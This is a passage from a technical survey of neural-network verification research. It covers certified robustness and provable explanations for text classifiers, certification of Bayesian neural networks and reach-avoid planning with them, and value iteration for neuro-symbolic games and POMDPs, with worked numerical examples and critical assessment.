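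To fix this, Murray calculates how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the perturbation set, and certifies an image only if its lead is large enough to cover that shift as well. The new check rejected every certificate that the search had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per image. Certified accuracy fell only slightly except on the colour photographs, where measurements from a higher-precision run of the network recovered most of the loss. A proof assistant has checked the theorems behind the method, but the certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program with no machine-checked proof.

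## Certified robustness and guaranteed explanations for text classifiers

A photograph is still a photograph if every pixel gets slightly lighter, but words are discrete and can't be changed by such small amounts. To apply the methods developed for images to text, a verifier needs another space in which to measure small changes to a sentence.

Text classifiers usually represent words with an embedding, a table that assigns each word in a vocabulary a vector of, say, 50 numbers. Words used in similar ways get nearby vectors. The network receives only these vectors, so a verifier can define a region around the vectors of a film review and try to prove that the network's decision is the same throughout. But a vocabulary of 88,587 words occupies only 88,587 points in a continuous space, so almost every point in the region corresponds to no word. A proof still covers any real words inside the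 region, but a failed proof is harder to interpret because the point that changes the decision may not correspond to any real text.

### The safe radius of a review

*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applies the maximum safe radius to text classification. It varies the embeddings of only selected words, usually one at a time, and divides the radius by the diameter of the embedding space. When a single word is varied, a result above 1 means that no replacement for that word can change the classifier's decision.

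The lower bound comes from linear relaxation. Two existing tools, CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for recurrent ones, propagate a box around the chosen word's vector through the network while the other words stay fixed.

The researchers compute the upper bound using Monte Carlo tree search, as DeepGame does for images. Each level of the tree replaces one more word. Replacements come from the nearest 1,000 or 10,000 words, and the search favours branches where the network's confidence falls furthest. A filter discards replacements that are the wrong part of speech.

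The researchers tested two collections of film reviews, IMDB (cut to 100 words) and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST (25 words), and two collections of news items. The networks were small and deliberately plain: a three-layer convolutional network with 150 filters, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 256 units. The table shows the effect of embedding size when they trained the embedding together with the classifier. The radii are average lower bounds for replacing one word, as a share of the diameter.

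| Numbers per word | SST accuracy | SST radius | IMDB accuracy | IMDB radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.0% | 0.278 | 78.9% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 75.6% | 0.141 | 78.8% | 0.67 |
| 25 | 75.7% | 0.023 | 78.0% | 0.25 |
| 50 | 81.1% | 0.004 | 78.0% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 81.8% | 0.002 | 77.8% | 0.03 |

On the short SST texts, a larger embedding raised accuracy by about seven points but reduced the provable radius by more than 99%. On IMDB, it did not improve accuracy. Long reviews were generally more robust, probably because the evidence is spread over many words. For some of them, the lower bound exceeded 1.

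The bounds were far apart on SST. With a standard 50-number embedding called GloVe, the average lower bound was 0.007 and the average upper bound was 0.646. The upper average is high mainly because the researchers recorded the full diameter whenever the search found no change of decision. The search found a change for about 37% of words, at a distance of about 0.05, working back from the averages. For those words the bounds differ by a factor of roughly eight, compared with about ninety for the overall averages.

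Changing "China" to "U.S." in a technology story made the network classify it as world news, so the classification depended on a country's name. Other replacements are hardly fair tests because they change the meaning of the text. In "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre", the search replaced "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently". The filter checks grammar but not meaning, and La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that judging similarity of meaning would require the context.

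Distance between word embeddings can also be a poor measure of similarity in meaning. GloVe places words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so "good" ends up near "bad". Counter-fitting corrects for this by pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. On one of the news collections, it doubled the lower bound on robustness for a five-dimensional embedding, from 0.072 to 0.145 before scaling. But that classifier chose the correct topic out of four only 46% of the time, so the extra robustness was of little use.

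### Explanations that come with a proof

A word with a small safe radius can sway the classifier's decision, so the radius is also a rough measure of the word's importance. But it is calculated for one word at a time, and a user may want to know which words together were enough to determine the decision.

*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny et al., 2021) defines an explanation as a set of words from the text that, when held fixed, provably keeps the decision the same wherever the other words move within their allowed regions. The user assigns each word a positive cost, and an optimal explanation is one with the lowest total cost. If every word has cost 1, an optimal explanation is one with the fewest words.

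In most of the experiments, a word's allowed region was the smallest box containing the vectors of its k nearest neighbours. Some limit of this kind is essential because, if the other words could become anything, the only set of words that guaranteed the prediction would usually be the whole text, which would not help explain it.

For example, suppose a classifier adds up a score for each word in the made-up review "Gorgeous, funny film by Smith" and labels the review positive if the total is above zero.

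| Word | Score | Lowest score in its box | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| gorgeous | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| funny | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| film | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| by | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smith | 1 | −3 | 4 |

The total is 7, so a set of words is an explanation if the possible losses of all the other words add up to less than 7. No single word is enough. Fixing "gorgeous" alone, for example, leaves possible losses of 10. Fixing "gorgeous" and "funny" leaves 6, so those two words guarantee a positive verdict, as do "gorgeous" and "Smith".

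A real network doesn't add up scores like this, so each check is itself a verification problem. The researchers ran the checks with two existing verifiers, Marabou (which grew out of Reluplex) and Neurify. A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible sets of words, so they adapted two algorithms to avoid trying them all.

The first algorithm learns from failures:

1. It starts with the empty set, and the verifier finds a counterexample, say one that changes "gorgeous" and "funny". Any explanation must therefore fix at least one of those two words.
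2. It tries the cheapest set that does so, say "gorgeous" alone. The verifier finds a counterexample that changes "funny" and "Smith".
3. "Funny" alone meets both conditions, so that comes next. It fails because of a change to "gorgeous" and "Smith".
4. No single word now meets all three conditions. The algorithm tries "gorgeous" and "funny", and the verifier proves the decision safe.

A hitting set contains at least one member of every set on a list. Each candidate is an optimal hitting set for the counterexamples found so far, and every explanation must also be a hitting set for them, so the first candidate to pass is an optimal explanation.

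The second algorithm looks for the words that can safely vary together and have the highest total weight. The remaining words are the explanation, which logicians call a minimum satisfying assignment. In the example, the algorithm frees "by", "film" and "Smith", with losses of 6, and then finds that it can't free either of the other words as well. It backtracks to look for a way to free four words, abandoning any branch that can no longer reach four, and finds none.

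Neither algorithm was always faster. The hitting-set algorithm often failed to finish until the researchers added a routine that looks for counterexamples changing very few words, since these narrow the choice of explanation most. On one tweet, the hitting-set algorithm timed out after two hours without the routine and took 25 minutes with it, while the second algorithm took 0.44 seconds. On another tweet, the hitting-set algorithm with the routine took 159 seconds and the second algorithm took 931.

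### Requiring and forbidding words

The cost function also lets a user exclude words. If "Smith" has a cost of 5 and every other word has a cost of 1, any explanation without "Smith" has a lower total cost than any explanation with it, so the algorithm returns "gorgeous" and "funny". If the user requires a word, the algorithm considers only sets that include it.

Excluding protected words from explanations gives a test for bias. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if changing only the protected words, within their regions, can alter it. They prove that this happens exactly when every explanation includes at least one of those words. Suppose Smith's score could fall from 1 to −7. The loss of 8 would turn the review negative with every other word unchanged, so every explanation would have to include the name. In one of their examples, a network that reads ten words had no explanation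 for its verdict on *Austin Powers in Goldmember* that left out the proper names.

If an explanation without the names exists, no name inside the box can change the decision. The absence of such an explanation is weaker evidence, because the decision may change only at a point in the box that is not a name, or not even a word. An analyst should therefore look for a real replacement name that changes the decision before concluding that the classifier relies on names.

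### How often ordinary explanations fail the test

Anchors, a popular explanation tool, also returns a few words that supposedly guarantee the decision. It estimates their precision by repeatedly replacing the other words with suggestions from a language model and counting how often the decision stays the same. On fully connected networks, its explanations had an average precision of 99.6% for SST and 97.5% for tweets, but when La Malfa and colleagues checked every point in the boxes, only 12.5% and 7.5% of the explanations were robust. On convolutional networks, 0% and 5.4% were robust.

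This resembles the contrast between random noise and adversarial examples in images, but the comparison is a little harsh on Anchors. As the researchers point out, Anchors has no worst-case guarantee. It also samples real words, while the boxes contain many points that aren't words. The two methods can be combined by giving the algorithms an Anchors explanation as a required set, and they then find the fewest extra words that make it provable.

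A guaranteed explanation describes the network, which may be a poor classifier. Such explanations are useful for debugging. One network classified "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative, and the explanation showed that it relied on strongly charged words instead of the double negation. Explanations for the weaker classifiers also contained words such as "film" and "and".

The networks had at most six layers and 20,000 parameters, represented each word with five numbers, and took inputs of 10 to 100 words. Even with networks this small, when the region was wider and had a simpler shape, each explanation took an average of 42 minutes with one algorithm and 59 minutes with the other.

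### The group's own objection

*The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) criticises the notion of robustness behind this work and much of the rest of the field. Part of the criticism is that a point in the embedding space can block a certificate even if it corresponds to no word. The paper also objects that "good" and "bad" are neighbours in that space, although a classifier that treats them alike is wrong.

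Their main objection would hold even with a perfect embedding, because people often reword text but seldom do it one synonym at a time. A certificate for "the movie was good" may cover "the film was nice", but it can't cover "an enjoyable thriller", because no word-for-word swap turns one into the other.

They propose semantic robustness instead. A linguistic rule generates new texts from an original, for instance by negating it, and a classifier is robust to the rule if it does nearly as well on the new texts as on the original. The rule may change the correct label. "The movie was not good" should get the opposite label from "the movie was good", so a robust classifier has to change its decision.

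The negation tests used sentences built from templates such as "This [genre] movie is not very [negative word]", which counts as positive. The experiments covered 20 networks of each of four designs, with about 40,000 parameters per network. All four designs classified roughly 90% of the ordinary SST test sentences correctly. On negated sentences, their average accuracy was between 40% and 48%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Extra training on negation raised accuracy from 48% to 64% for LSTMs and from 48% to 60% for networks with self-attention, but barely helped the other two designs.

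La Malfa and Kwiatkowska found that training for robustness in the usual sense did not make classifiers reliable on negation or mixed sentiment. The method they tested uses interval bounds to keep the decision constant in a small region. It left fully connected networks at about 40% accuracy on negation and cut their accuracy on mixed praise and criticism from 47% to below 30%. Convolutional networks improved on negation from 38% to as much as 50%, which is chance level. BERT, a language model with over 100 million parameters and no such training, reached 79% on negation, 70% on mixed sentiment and 84% on sarcasm. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska attribute BERT's results mainly to its pre-training on large amounts of text.

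These experiments cover negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm, but the point about paraphrases, the most damaging one for certificates, rests on argument and examples. Semantic robustness is a better property to test, but the experiments measure it as accuracy on generated sentences, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

### Certifying whole sentences

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, tried to prove that classifiers are robust to rewording. They embed whole sentences instead of single words, so a paraphrase can be close to the original in the embedding space even if the two share no words. Their classifiers recognise two kinds of question that call for caution, medical queries and users asking whether they are talking to a machine.

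Casadio and colleagues report two measures, and improving one tends to worsen the other. Verifiability is the share of regions that a verifier can certify. Generalisability is the share of automatically altered sentences, such as those with typos or with dropped or reordered words, whose vectors fall inside the regions. With tiny cubes around the machine-identity questions, the verifier certified 89% of the regions, but the cubes contained only 2% of 144,500 altered sentences. For medical queries, it certified 98% of the regions, but the cubes contained only 10 of 11,209 altered sentences. They call such results "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless".

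Their remedy is to build each region from language. They alter a sentence in several ways, embed all the versions and draw a box around them, rotated to fit tightly. For the machine-identity questions, boxes built from word-level changes caught 48% of the altered sentences. Marabou certified only 12% of these boxes at first, and 45% after the researchers trained the network on the worst points inside them. For medical queries, with rephrasings by a language model, the boxes caught 29% and the best verifier certified 88%. The shares of sentences caught include boxes that no verifier certified, so the share with an actual proof behind it must be lower. (The researchers describe this as the first use of a complete solver on text, although the Oxford group had used Marabou for its explanations three years earlier.)

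The proof also depends on the altered sentences keeping their meaning, which they don't always do. Two people checked the chatbot Vicuna's rephrasings of the machine-identity questions and judged that the original label still applied to 78% and 70% of them. Asked to rephrase the medical query "Hair loss!", Vicuna wrote "Baldness is upon thee!" A verifier can certify a region built from such sentences without mathematical error even if the region contains sentences that belong to the other class. Casadio and colleagues therefore propose reporting how many regions contain sentences from the other class.

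This partly meets the objection in *The King is Naked*, but the proof covers a smaller part of the system. The certified network in the main experiments has 30 inputs, 128 hidden units and a few thousand parameters. The proof does not cover how the encoder, which has 22 million parameters, turns sentences into vectors. In the earlier work that Casadio and colleagues survey, proofs that hold with certainty stop at networks of about a million parameters. Randomised smoothing reaches about a billion, but it certifies a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and only with a stated confidence.

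## Guarantees for networks with uncertain weights

A network with fixed weights gives one answer for each input, even where it had little training data. A Bayesian neural network has a distribution over its weights, so it represents many networks, and those that fit the data best count most. Disagreement among them indicates that the answer is uncertain. A Bayesian neural network is harder to certify because a proof must cover a range of weights as well as a range of inputs.

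### From data to a distribution over weights

Training starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights chosen before seeing any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each weight setting w by the probability that w gives to the training data D:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w).

The result is called the posterior. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and output w·x, and the prior on w is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If 24 measurements at x = 1, each with noise of standard deviation 1, average 1.04, the posterior is normal with a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A Bayesian neural network predicts by averaging the outputs of all the networks in the population, and a classifier picks the class with the highest average probability.

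This example has an exact solution because the output is linear in the weight. With thousands of weights and nonlinear units, nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so researchers approximate it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples weight settings. It assumes nothing about the posterior's shape and approaches the right answer as the number of samples grows, but it is hard to apply to large networks. Variational inference instead finds the closest match to the posterior within a convenient family of distributions, usually normal distributions in which every weight varies independently. Monte Carlo dropout needs even less computation and generates random networks by switching off parts of a single network.

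### Two meanings of safety

Let T be the perturbation set and S the set of acceptable outputs. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, distinguish two properties:

- Probabilistic safety is the posterior probability that a randomly drawn network gives an acceptable output for every x in T.
- Decision safety holds if the averaged decision is acceptable for every x in T.

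Neither implies the other. Suppose the posterior consists of three equally likely networks that choose between two classes, and T contains three inputs. Each network gives the right class a probability of 0.1 at a different input and 0.9 at the other two. The average at every input is about 0.63, so the decision is always right. But every network is wrong at one input, so the probabilistic safety is zero.

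For the reverse case, suppose 90% of the networks in the population give the right class a probability of 0.51 everywhere, while the other 10% give it 0.1 at one input. Probabilistic safety is 0.9, but the average probability at that input is 0.47 and the decision is wrong.

Probabilistic safety can imply decision safety if the networks favour the right class by a large enough margin. An inequality in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) implies that if networks holding 90% of the posterior all give the right class a probability of at least 0.6 throughout T, the average over the whole posterior is at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. With two classes, any average above 0.5 is enough for decision safety.

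### Adding up boxes of weights

The 2020 paper computes a lower bound on probabilistic safety. The algorithm draws a weight setting from the posterior and puts a box around it, which allows each weight to vary by a chosen margin. It then bounds the outputs for all weights in the box and all inputs in T together. If every output is acceptable, the algorithm adds the box's posterior probability to the lower bound. The boxes must not overlap, or the algorithm would count some networks twice.

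In the one-weight example, let x range from 0.9 to 1.1 and require an output above 0.5. The worst input is 0.9, so a network is safe exactly when w is above 0.5/0.9, or 0.556. That has posterior probability 0.987. Four boxes come close to this figure:

| Range of w | Lowest output | Verdict | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.36 | Not proved | 0.021 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.54 | Safe | 0.136 |
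| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.72 | Safe | 0.683 |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.08 | Safe | 0.157 |

The probabilities of the safe boxes add up to 0.976. The shortfall comes mostly from weights between 0.556 and 0.6, which are safe but share a box with unsafe ones. Decision safety is easier to settle here because the average output is x itself, which is never below 0.9.

To compute interval or linear bounds for a real network, the algorithm has to multiply a range of weights by a range of inputs. The smallest and largest products always occur at endpoints of the two ranges. If a weight lies between −1 and 2 and its input between 0 and 3, the four products of endpoints are 0, −3, 0 and 6, so the result lies between −3 and 6.

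The 2023 paper adds upper bounds by finding boxes in which every network fails. It also bounds the averaged decision. For each box, the method multiplies the box's posterior probability by the lowest probability that any network in the box assigns to the right class, and it counts weights outside the boxes as assigning zero. If the boxes hold 95% of the posterior and every network in them assigns the right class a probability of at least 0.7, the average is at least 0.665.

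### Sampling networks instead

In an earlier paper, *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) sample networks from the posterior instead of using boxes. They check each network with a verifier for ordinary networks, in this case DeepGO. The share that passes is an estimate of probabilistic safety with a statistical guarantee.

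They allowed an error of 0.075 either way and a 7.5% chance of exceeding it, which requires sampling at most 292 networks. The program stops sooner if the estimated probability is clearly near 0 or 1. In the one-weight example, about 288 of 292 sampled weights would pass, so the user could say with 92.5% confidence that probabilistic safety is at least 0.91. An error of 0.01 could require more than 16,000 networks, each of which would have to be verified separately.

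DeepGO could handle only a few pixels at a time, so for whole images the researchers attacked each sampled network instead of verifying it. An attack can miss an adversarial example, so those results may overstate safety. Checking an image took about two minutes.

The box method is meant to give a bound that holds with certainty for the whole posterior. HMC, however, represents the posterior as a finite list of samples, so the boxes shrink to single points. The program then checks each sampled network, much as Cardelli and colleagues do, and its certificate covers only those networks, not the true posterior they came from.

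### How far the box method reaches

The 2020 experiments included a network with 512 hidden units that advises aircraft whether to climb or descend. For one requirement, using 10,500 sampled boxes per run, interval bounds proved a probabilistic safety of at least 0.974 in 136 seconds, and linear bounds raised this to 0.980 in 723 seconds. The method also gave high bounds for digit classifiers with close to a million weights, but the bounds for those with two hidden layers covered pixel changes of at most 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, adjacent grey levels differ by about 0.004, so the allowed changes were too small to produce a different digital image.

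The largest study in the 2023 paper covers 40 networks that advise aircraft which way to turn. Wicker and colleagues divided the possible encounters into 1.8 million regions and reported that 74% were safe (probabilistic safety above 0.98), 21% were unsafe (below 0.05) and 6% were undecided. The networks were 92% accurate, so roughly 18% of their decisions were correct but not robust. Advice to turn sharply left or right did worst, possibly because the training data contained fewer examples of it.

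These figures are hard to reconcile with the method as described. With independent normal weights, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities for each weight. A range of 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean holds 98.76% of the probability for one weight, but for 1,000 weights the product is about four in a million. The aircraft networks have more weights than that, and the paper describes using five boxes of this size per region, which cannot add up to 0.98. The description of the settings must therefore be incomplete, and these percentages are provisional until someone reproduces them from the published code. The same doubt applies to the paper's results for digits and road signs, which also use a few boxes of similar width for even larger networks.

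With that caution, the road-sign experiment shows how much accuracy a network can lose when it is trained to be certifiable. The network had 471,000 parameters and distinguished two kinds of sign. Ordinary training gave 98% accuracy, but the researchers could not certify any images. They then trained with a method from *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which builds worst-case perturbations into the likelihood. This let them certify 53.8% of 250 images against changes of two grey levels, but accuracy fell to 72%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Wicker and colleagues concede that this is too low for deployment.

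They also certified the network's uncertainty, a guarantee with no equivalent for the networks in earlier sections. For eight of ten nonsense road signs, they report proving that no small change could make the network give either class a probability above 0.55. A vehicle could use such a guarantee to decide when to hand control to a person.

Later work from outside Oxford improves the search for safe boxes. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) proves that its lower bounds are tighter than those from sampled boxes, with improvements of up to 40% in its experiments.

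### From one prediction to a whole journey

A robot can learn from data how its actions change its position, and a Bayesian neural network can represent how uncertain the robot is about what it has learned. Planning with such a model means feeding each uncertain prediction into the next. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) showed how to bound the probability of meeting a reach-avoid requirement in this setting. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues added new ways to construct policies in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), the joint work by Kwiatkowska's and Abate's groups that appeared in a journal in 2024.

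The method divides the states into a grid of cells and works backwards from the deadline, much like value iteration in PRISM but with proved lower bounds in place of exact probabilities:

1. At the deadline, a cell is worth 1 if it lies in the goal and 0 otherwise. Unsafe cells are always worth 0.
2. One step earlier, suppose boxes of weights with 95% of the posterior provably take every state in cell A into the goal. Then A is worth at least 0.95.
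3. One step before that, suppose boxes with 90% of the posterior take every state in cell B into cells worth at least 0.95. Then B is worth at least 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855.

The calculation also allows for random disturbances and treats the rare large ones as failures. The program constructs a policy by trying a range of actions in each cell at each step and keeping the one with the highest bound.

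In the test problem, a puck had to slide around obstacles to a goal. Its state had four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity, and the program chose among 100 possible pushes. The table compares a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning with the one the program constructed. "Certified" is the share of states with a lower bound above zero.

| Obstacles | Policy | Success in simulation | Average lower bound | Certified |
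|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Learned | 79% | 0.21 | 64% |
| One | Constructed | 94% | 0.79 | 81% |
| Three | Learned | 81% | 0.19 | 48% |
| Three | Constructed | 94% | 0.60 | 62% |
| Zigzag of five | Learned | 82% | 0.19 | 19% |
| Zigzag of five | Constructed | 100% | 0.71 | 91% |

The constructed policies were easier to certify and more successful in simulation. The learned policies traded distance from obstacles against speed, while the constructed ones had to avoid passing near them. The simulated success rates are not directly comparable with the average bounds, because the bounds are averaged over all states, including some from which the puck may have no safe route.

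Certification over 50 steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores, and constructing a policy took eight hours. Grid size is the main barrier to solving larger problems. The grid for the one-obstacle layout had 30,625 cells (35 × 35 × 5 × 5), and letting the puck move in a third direction would multiply this by 175, to 5.4 million. Wicker and colleagues obtained a bound of about 0.5 for a 48-dimensional version, but only for a single step towards a nearby target.

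The bounds are also weaker for deeper networks. In one comparison, the average bound fell from 0.81 with one hidden layer to 0.62 with three. Drawing more samples raised the three-layer average to 0.87 but took 1.5 times as much computing time, so the drop came more from loose bounds than from a worse policy.

A less visible assumption is that the model draws new weights at every step, whereas the physics of a real puck stays the same throughout. Suppose the network's prediction of sideways drift has a standard deviation of 0.1 centimetres per step. If the error is the same at every step, the standard deviation of the puck's position after 25 steps is 2.5 centimetres. If the weights are redrawn each time, the errors partly cancel and it is only 0.5 centimetres. A certificate could therefore overstate how safely the puck can pass through a narrow gap. The researchers state this assumption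 and note that it is common in the field.

### The worst quarter of outcomes

An average can hide a minority of serious failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, measure conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of outcomes. They score a classifier by taking the highest probability it gives any wrong class and subtracting the probability it gives the right one, so a negative score means a correct answer. If 80% of outcomes score −0.9 and 20% score 0.8, the overall average is −0.56, but the average over the worst quarter is 0.46.

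They tested a network that classifies clothing images, with noise of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its score averaged −0.19 over all outcomes, 0.44 over the worst half and 0.89 over the worst quarter, with each figure accurate to within 0.1. A digit classifier scored close to −1 even over its worst quarter. The averages alone would have suggested that both networks were robust.

The tool RAC-BNN draws random inputs as well as random weights, so its guarantee is statistical. It needs more samples when the guarantee covers a smaller share of the worst outcomes. For the digits, with a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, it needs about 9,800 samples for the overall average and 154,000 for the worst quarter of outcomes.

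Zhang and colleagues report much tighter bounds than those from an earlier tool, BNN-DP. On the digits, the gap between their upper and lower bounds was 0.1 after four seconds, while BNN-DP's was 1.57 after 25 seconds. But BNN-DP bounds the average output for every input in a region, which is a stronger claim than one about randomly drawn inputs. The "worst quarter" is also the worst quarter of random cases, which seldom include adversarial examples, so an adversary could find a worse case.

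### A guarantee about which posterior?

The main objection to all these guarantees is that they depend on an approximate posterior, which may describe the world badly. In the one-weight example, a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a 1.3% chance of an unsafe network. If the correct standard deviation were 0.3, the chance would be 6.9%, about five times as high, and the certification would not reveal the mistake.

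The puck experiments show how this can mislead. On the one-obstacle layout, variational inference gave the learned policy an average lower bound of 0.40, while HMC gave 0.21. The variational model also had five to ten times less uncertainty about the dynamics. Wicker and colleagues note that variational inference is known to underestimate uncertainty, so the higher bound probably came from the less trustworthy model. Cardelli and colleagues saw something similar with digits. Networks trained by three methods had similar accuracy, but those trained with Monte Carlo dropout behaved almost like a single fixed network, and their estimated robustness jumped between 1 and 0.

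The choice of prior also matters. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compared several priors on a small dataset of breast-tumour measurements taken from digitised images. The network with the standard normal prior had the lowest share of safe outcomes and the highest share of unsafe ones.

The Oxford researchers address this partly by stating in the reach-avoid paper that their results are valid for "a specific BNN posterior". They also point out that the algorithms work with any method of approximation, so a user can substitute a better posterior. Constructing a policy for safety also helped, bringing the two average bounds on the one-obstacle layout to 0.76 and 0.79. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but both models learned from the same kind of data and could share errors. Trials on the real system can expose such errors, but only in the situations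 they cover.

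## Planning and games when a neural network does the seeing

In the puck experiments, a neural network predicted how the world would move. A network can also handle perception, for example by estimating roughly where a robot is, while explicit, symbolic rules determine what the robot does. Rui Yan, Gabriel Santos, Norman, Parker and Kwiatkowska have studied planning for such systems, which they call neuro-symbolic.

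### The parts of the model

*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) defines the model for two agents with opposite aims. The model resembles the concurrent games that PRISM-games solves, except that the environment is continuous.

- The environment's state s_E is a list of real numbers, such as the coordinates of two cars.
- Agent i has a finite set Locᵢ of local states, such as the parking spot a driver currently prefers, and a finite set of actions.
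- Its observation function, obsᵢ: Loc₁ × Loc₂ × S_E → Perᵢ, is a network classifier that outputs one of finitely many percepts, such as "row 2, column 3".
- Both agents act at the same time. Chance then picks their next local states with known probabilities, a fixed rule gives the next s_E, and each agent stores a new percept.
- A reward function gives a number for each state and pair of actions. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by βᵏ, where the discount factor β is below 1.

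In the paper's example, two cars drive on a square 4 units wide with two parking spots, and a classifier sorts positions into 16 cells. The first driver earns 1,000 for reaching the preferred spot alone, earns 500 for reaching it with the other car in the same cell, and loses 1,000 if the cars meet in a cell on the way. The second driver tries to minimize the first driver's total. If both cars are heading for the spot and the second appears closer to it, the first driver switches to the other spot with probability 0.5.

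### Cutting space where the percept changes

PRISM needs a finite list of states, but a square has infinitely many points. The preimages of a ReLU classifier consist of flat-sided regions within which the percept never changes, so value iteration can work on regions instead of points.

Imagine a robot in a corridor at a position x between 0 and 3. The network outputs "door" when x is above 2 and "corridor" otherwise. Each step to the right covers 0.5, and the robot earns 10 whenever the percept is "door". With β = 0.8, the values develop like this:

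| Round | 0 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 | Above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 0 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 24.4 |

Each round adds a cut at the point from which one step reaches an existing boundary. If the network's boundary were at 1.93, the new cuts would fall at 1.43 and 0.93. A fixed grid of half-unit cells would miss these cuts and put positions with different values in the same cell.

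For the game, the program splits each region until every pair of actions sends each piece into a single region from the previous round. It then solves the payoff table at one point in each piece by linear programming, as PRISM-games does for each state. One point is enough because the table is the same throughout the piece. The method requires rewards that are constant within regions and motion that preserves a finite division into regions. If the motion is also linear and invertible, the pieces keep flat sides.

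Yan and colleagues solved the parking game in 46 rounds, which took just over an hour, using a classifier with boundaries on a plain grid. The final division had 64 cells for each car, giving 4,096 joint regions for each parking preference. They had also computed the regions for a small neural network, but did not report a solution of the game with it.

Some of the first driver's moves look odd because the driver delays crashes it can't avoid. With β = 0.6, the penalty for a crash is 1,000 if it happens now but only 216 if it happens three steps later.

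The stopping rule also does not guarantee a bound on the error. A standard bound for discounted problems limits the error here to 1.5 times the largest change between rounds, but the paper suggests measuring the change at a finite set of points, which could miss the largest change.

The agents in this first model have an unrealistic advantage because their strategies can depend on the exact positions of both cars. The classifier affects the rewards, the change of parking spot, and when a car may park, but it does not limit what the agents know.

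The same group also studied agents whose aims are not directly opposed. In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022), they look for Nash equilibria and for correlated equilibria, in which agents coordinate through a shared signal such as a traffic light. They show that working backwards from the last step can produce arbitrarily bad equilibria, so they propose an approximate method that improves an equilibrium through repeated optimisation.

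### When the agent knows only what the network reports

*Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) considers a single agent that no longer knows its exact position. The model becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Because the agent has to act without knowing the true state, it keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in.

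Suppose the corridor robot is equally likely to be at 1.2, 1.4 or 1.7. It steps right and the percept is "door". Only a robot that started at 1.7 would now be past 2, so the belief narrows to 2.2. If the percept is instead "corridor", the robot is at 1.7 or 1.9, with probability one half each.

A plan can be good in one region and bad in another. Suppose the agent may be in region A or region B. Going left is worth 10 in A and 0 in B; going right is worth 0 in A and 10 in B; and going straight is worth 6 in both. If A and B are equally likely, the three plans average 5, 5 and 6, so the agent should go straight. If A has probability 0.9, going left averages 9 and is best.

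Exact value iteration keeps a list of such plans, each stored as a function that is constant within regions. With five actions and 16 percepts, the list can contain up to 5 plans after one round and 5¹⁷, or about 760 billion, after two, according to the paper's formula. Because the list grows far too quickly, the researchers adapted heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which computes lower and upper bounds on the value and improves them only at beliefs that matter for the value at the starting belief.

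The plans found so far give the lower bound, because the agent can always follow the best one. The upper bound comes from beliefs the program has already examined. If the agent can earn at most 10 both when it knows it is in A and when it knows it is in B, it can't earn more than 10 when it is unsure which it is in. In a continuous space, a new belief is seldom an exact mixture of old ones, so the program adds an allowance for the difference.

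The search repeats the following steps:

1. At the current belief, it picks the action with the highest upper bound.
2. Among the percepts that could follow, it picks the one with the largest excess gap between the bounds, weighted by the percept's probability, and moves to the resulting belief.
3. It adds a plan to the lower bound and a point to the upper bound at each belief it visits, both on the way out and on the way back.
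4. It stops when the bounds at the starting belief are within a chosen tolerance ε.

Yan and colleagues prove that the search terminates, that the true value lies between the bounds, and that the resulting policy is within ε of the best possible.

### Parking with a neural localiser

The 4-by-4 parking task used a network with 14 hidden units, trained to map a car's coordinates to a cell. The preimages of the 16 cells divided the square into 62 polygons, so the learned boundaries were less regular than a grid. An 8-by-8 version had 64 cells, four obstacles and a network with 15 hidden units. The starting belief was either a few exact points or a uniform distribution over one region.

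| Task | Starting belief | Regions in the stored plans | Lower bound | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, no obstacle | 3 points | 80,494 | 2,389.331 | 2,389.333 | 33 s |
| 4×4, no obstacle | 1 region | 36,467 | 2,047.999 | 2,048.000 | 99 s |
| 8×8, 4 obstacles | 3 points | 1,410,799 | 343.597 | 343.597 | 30 min |
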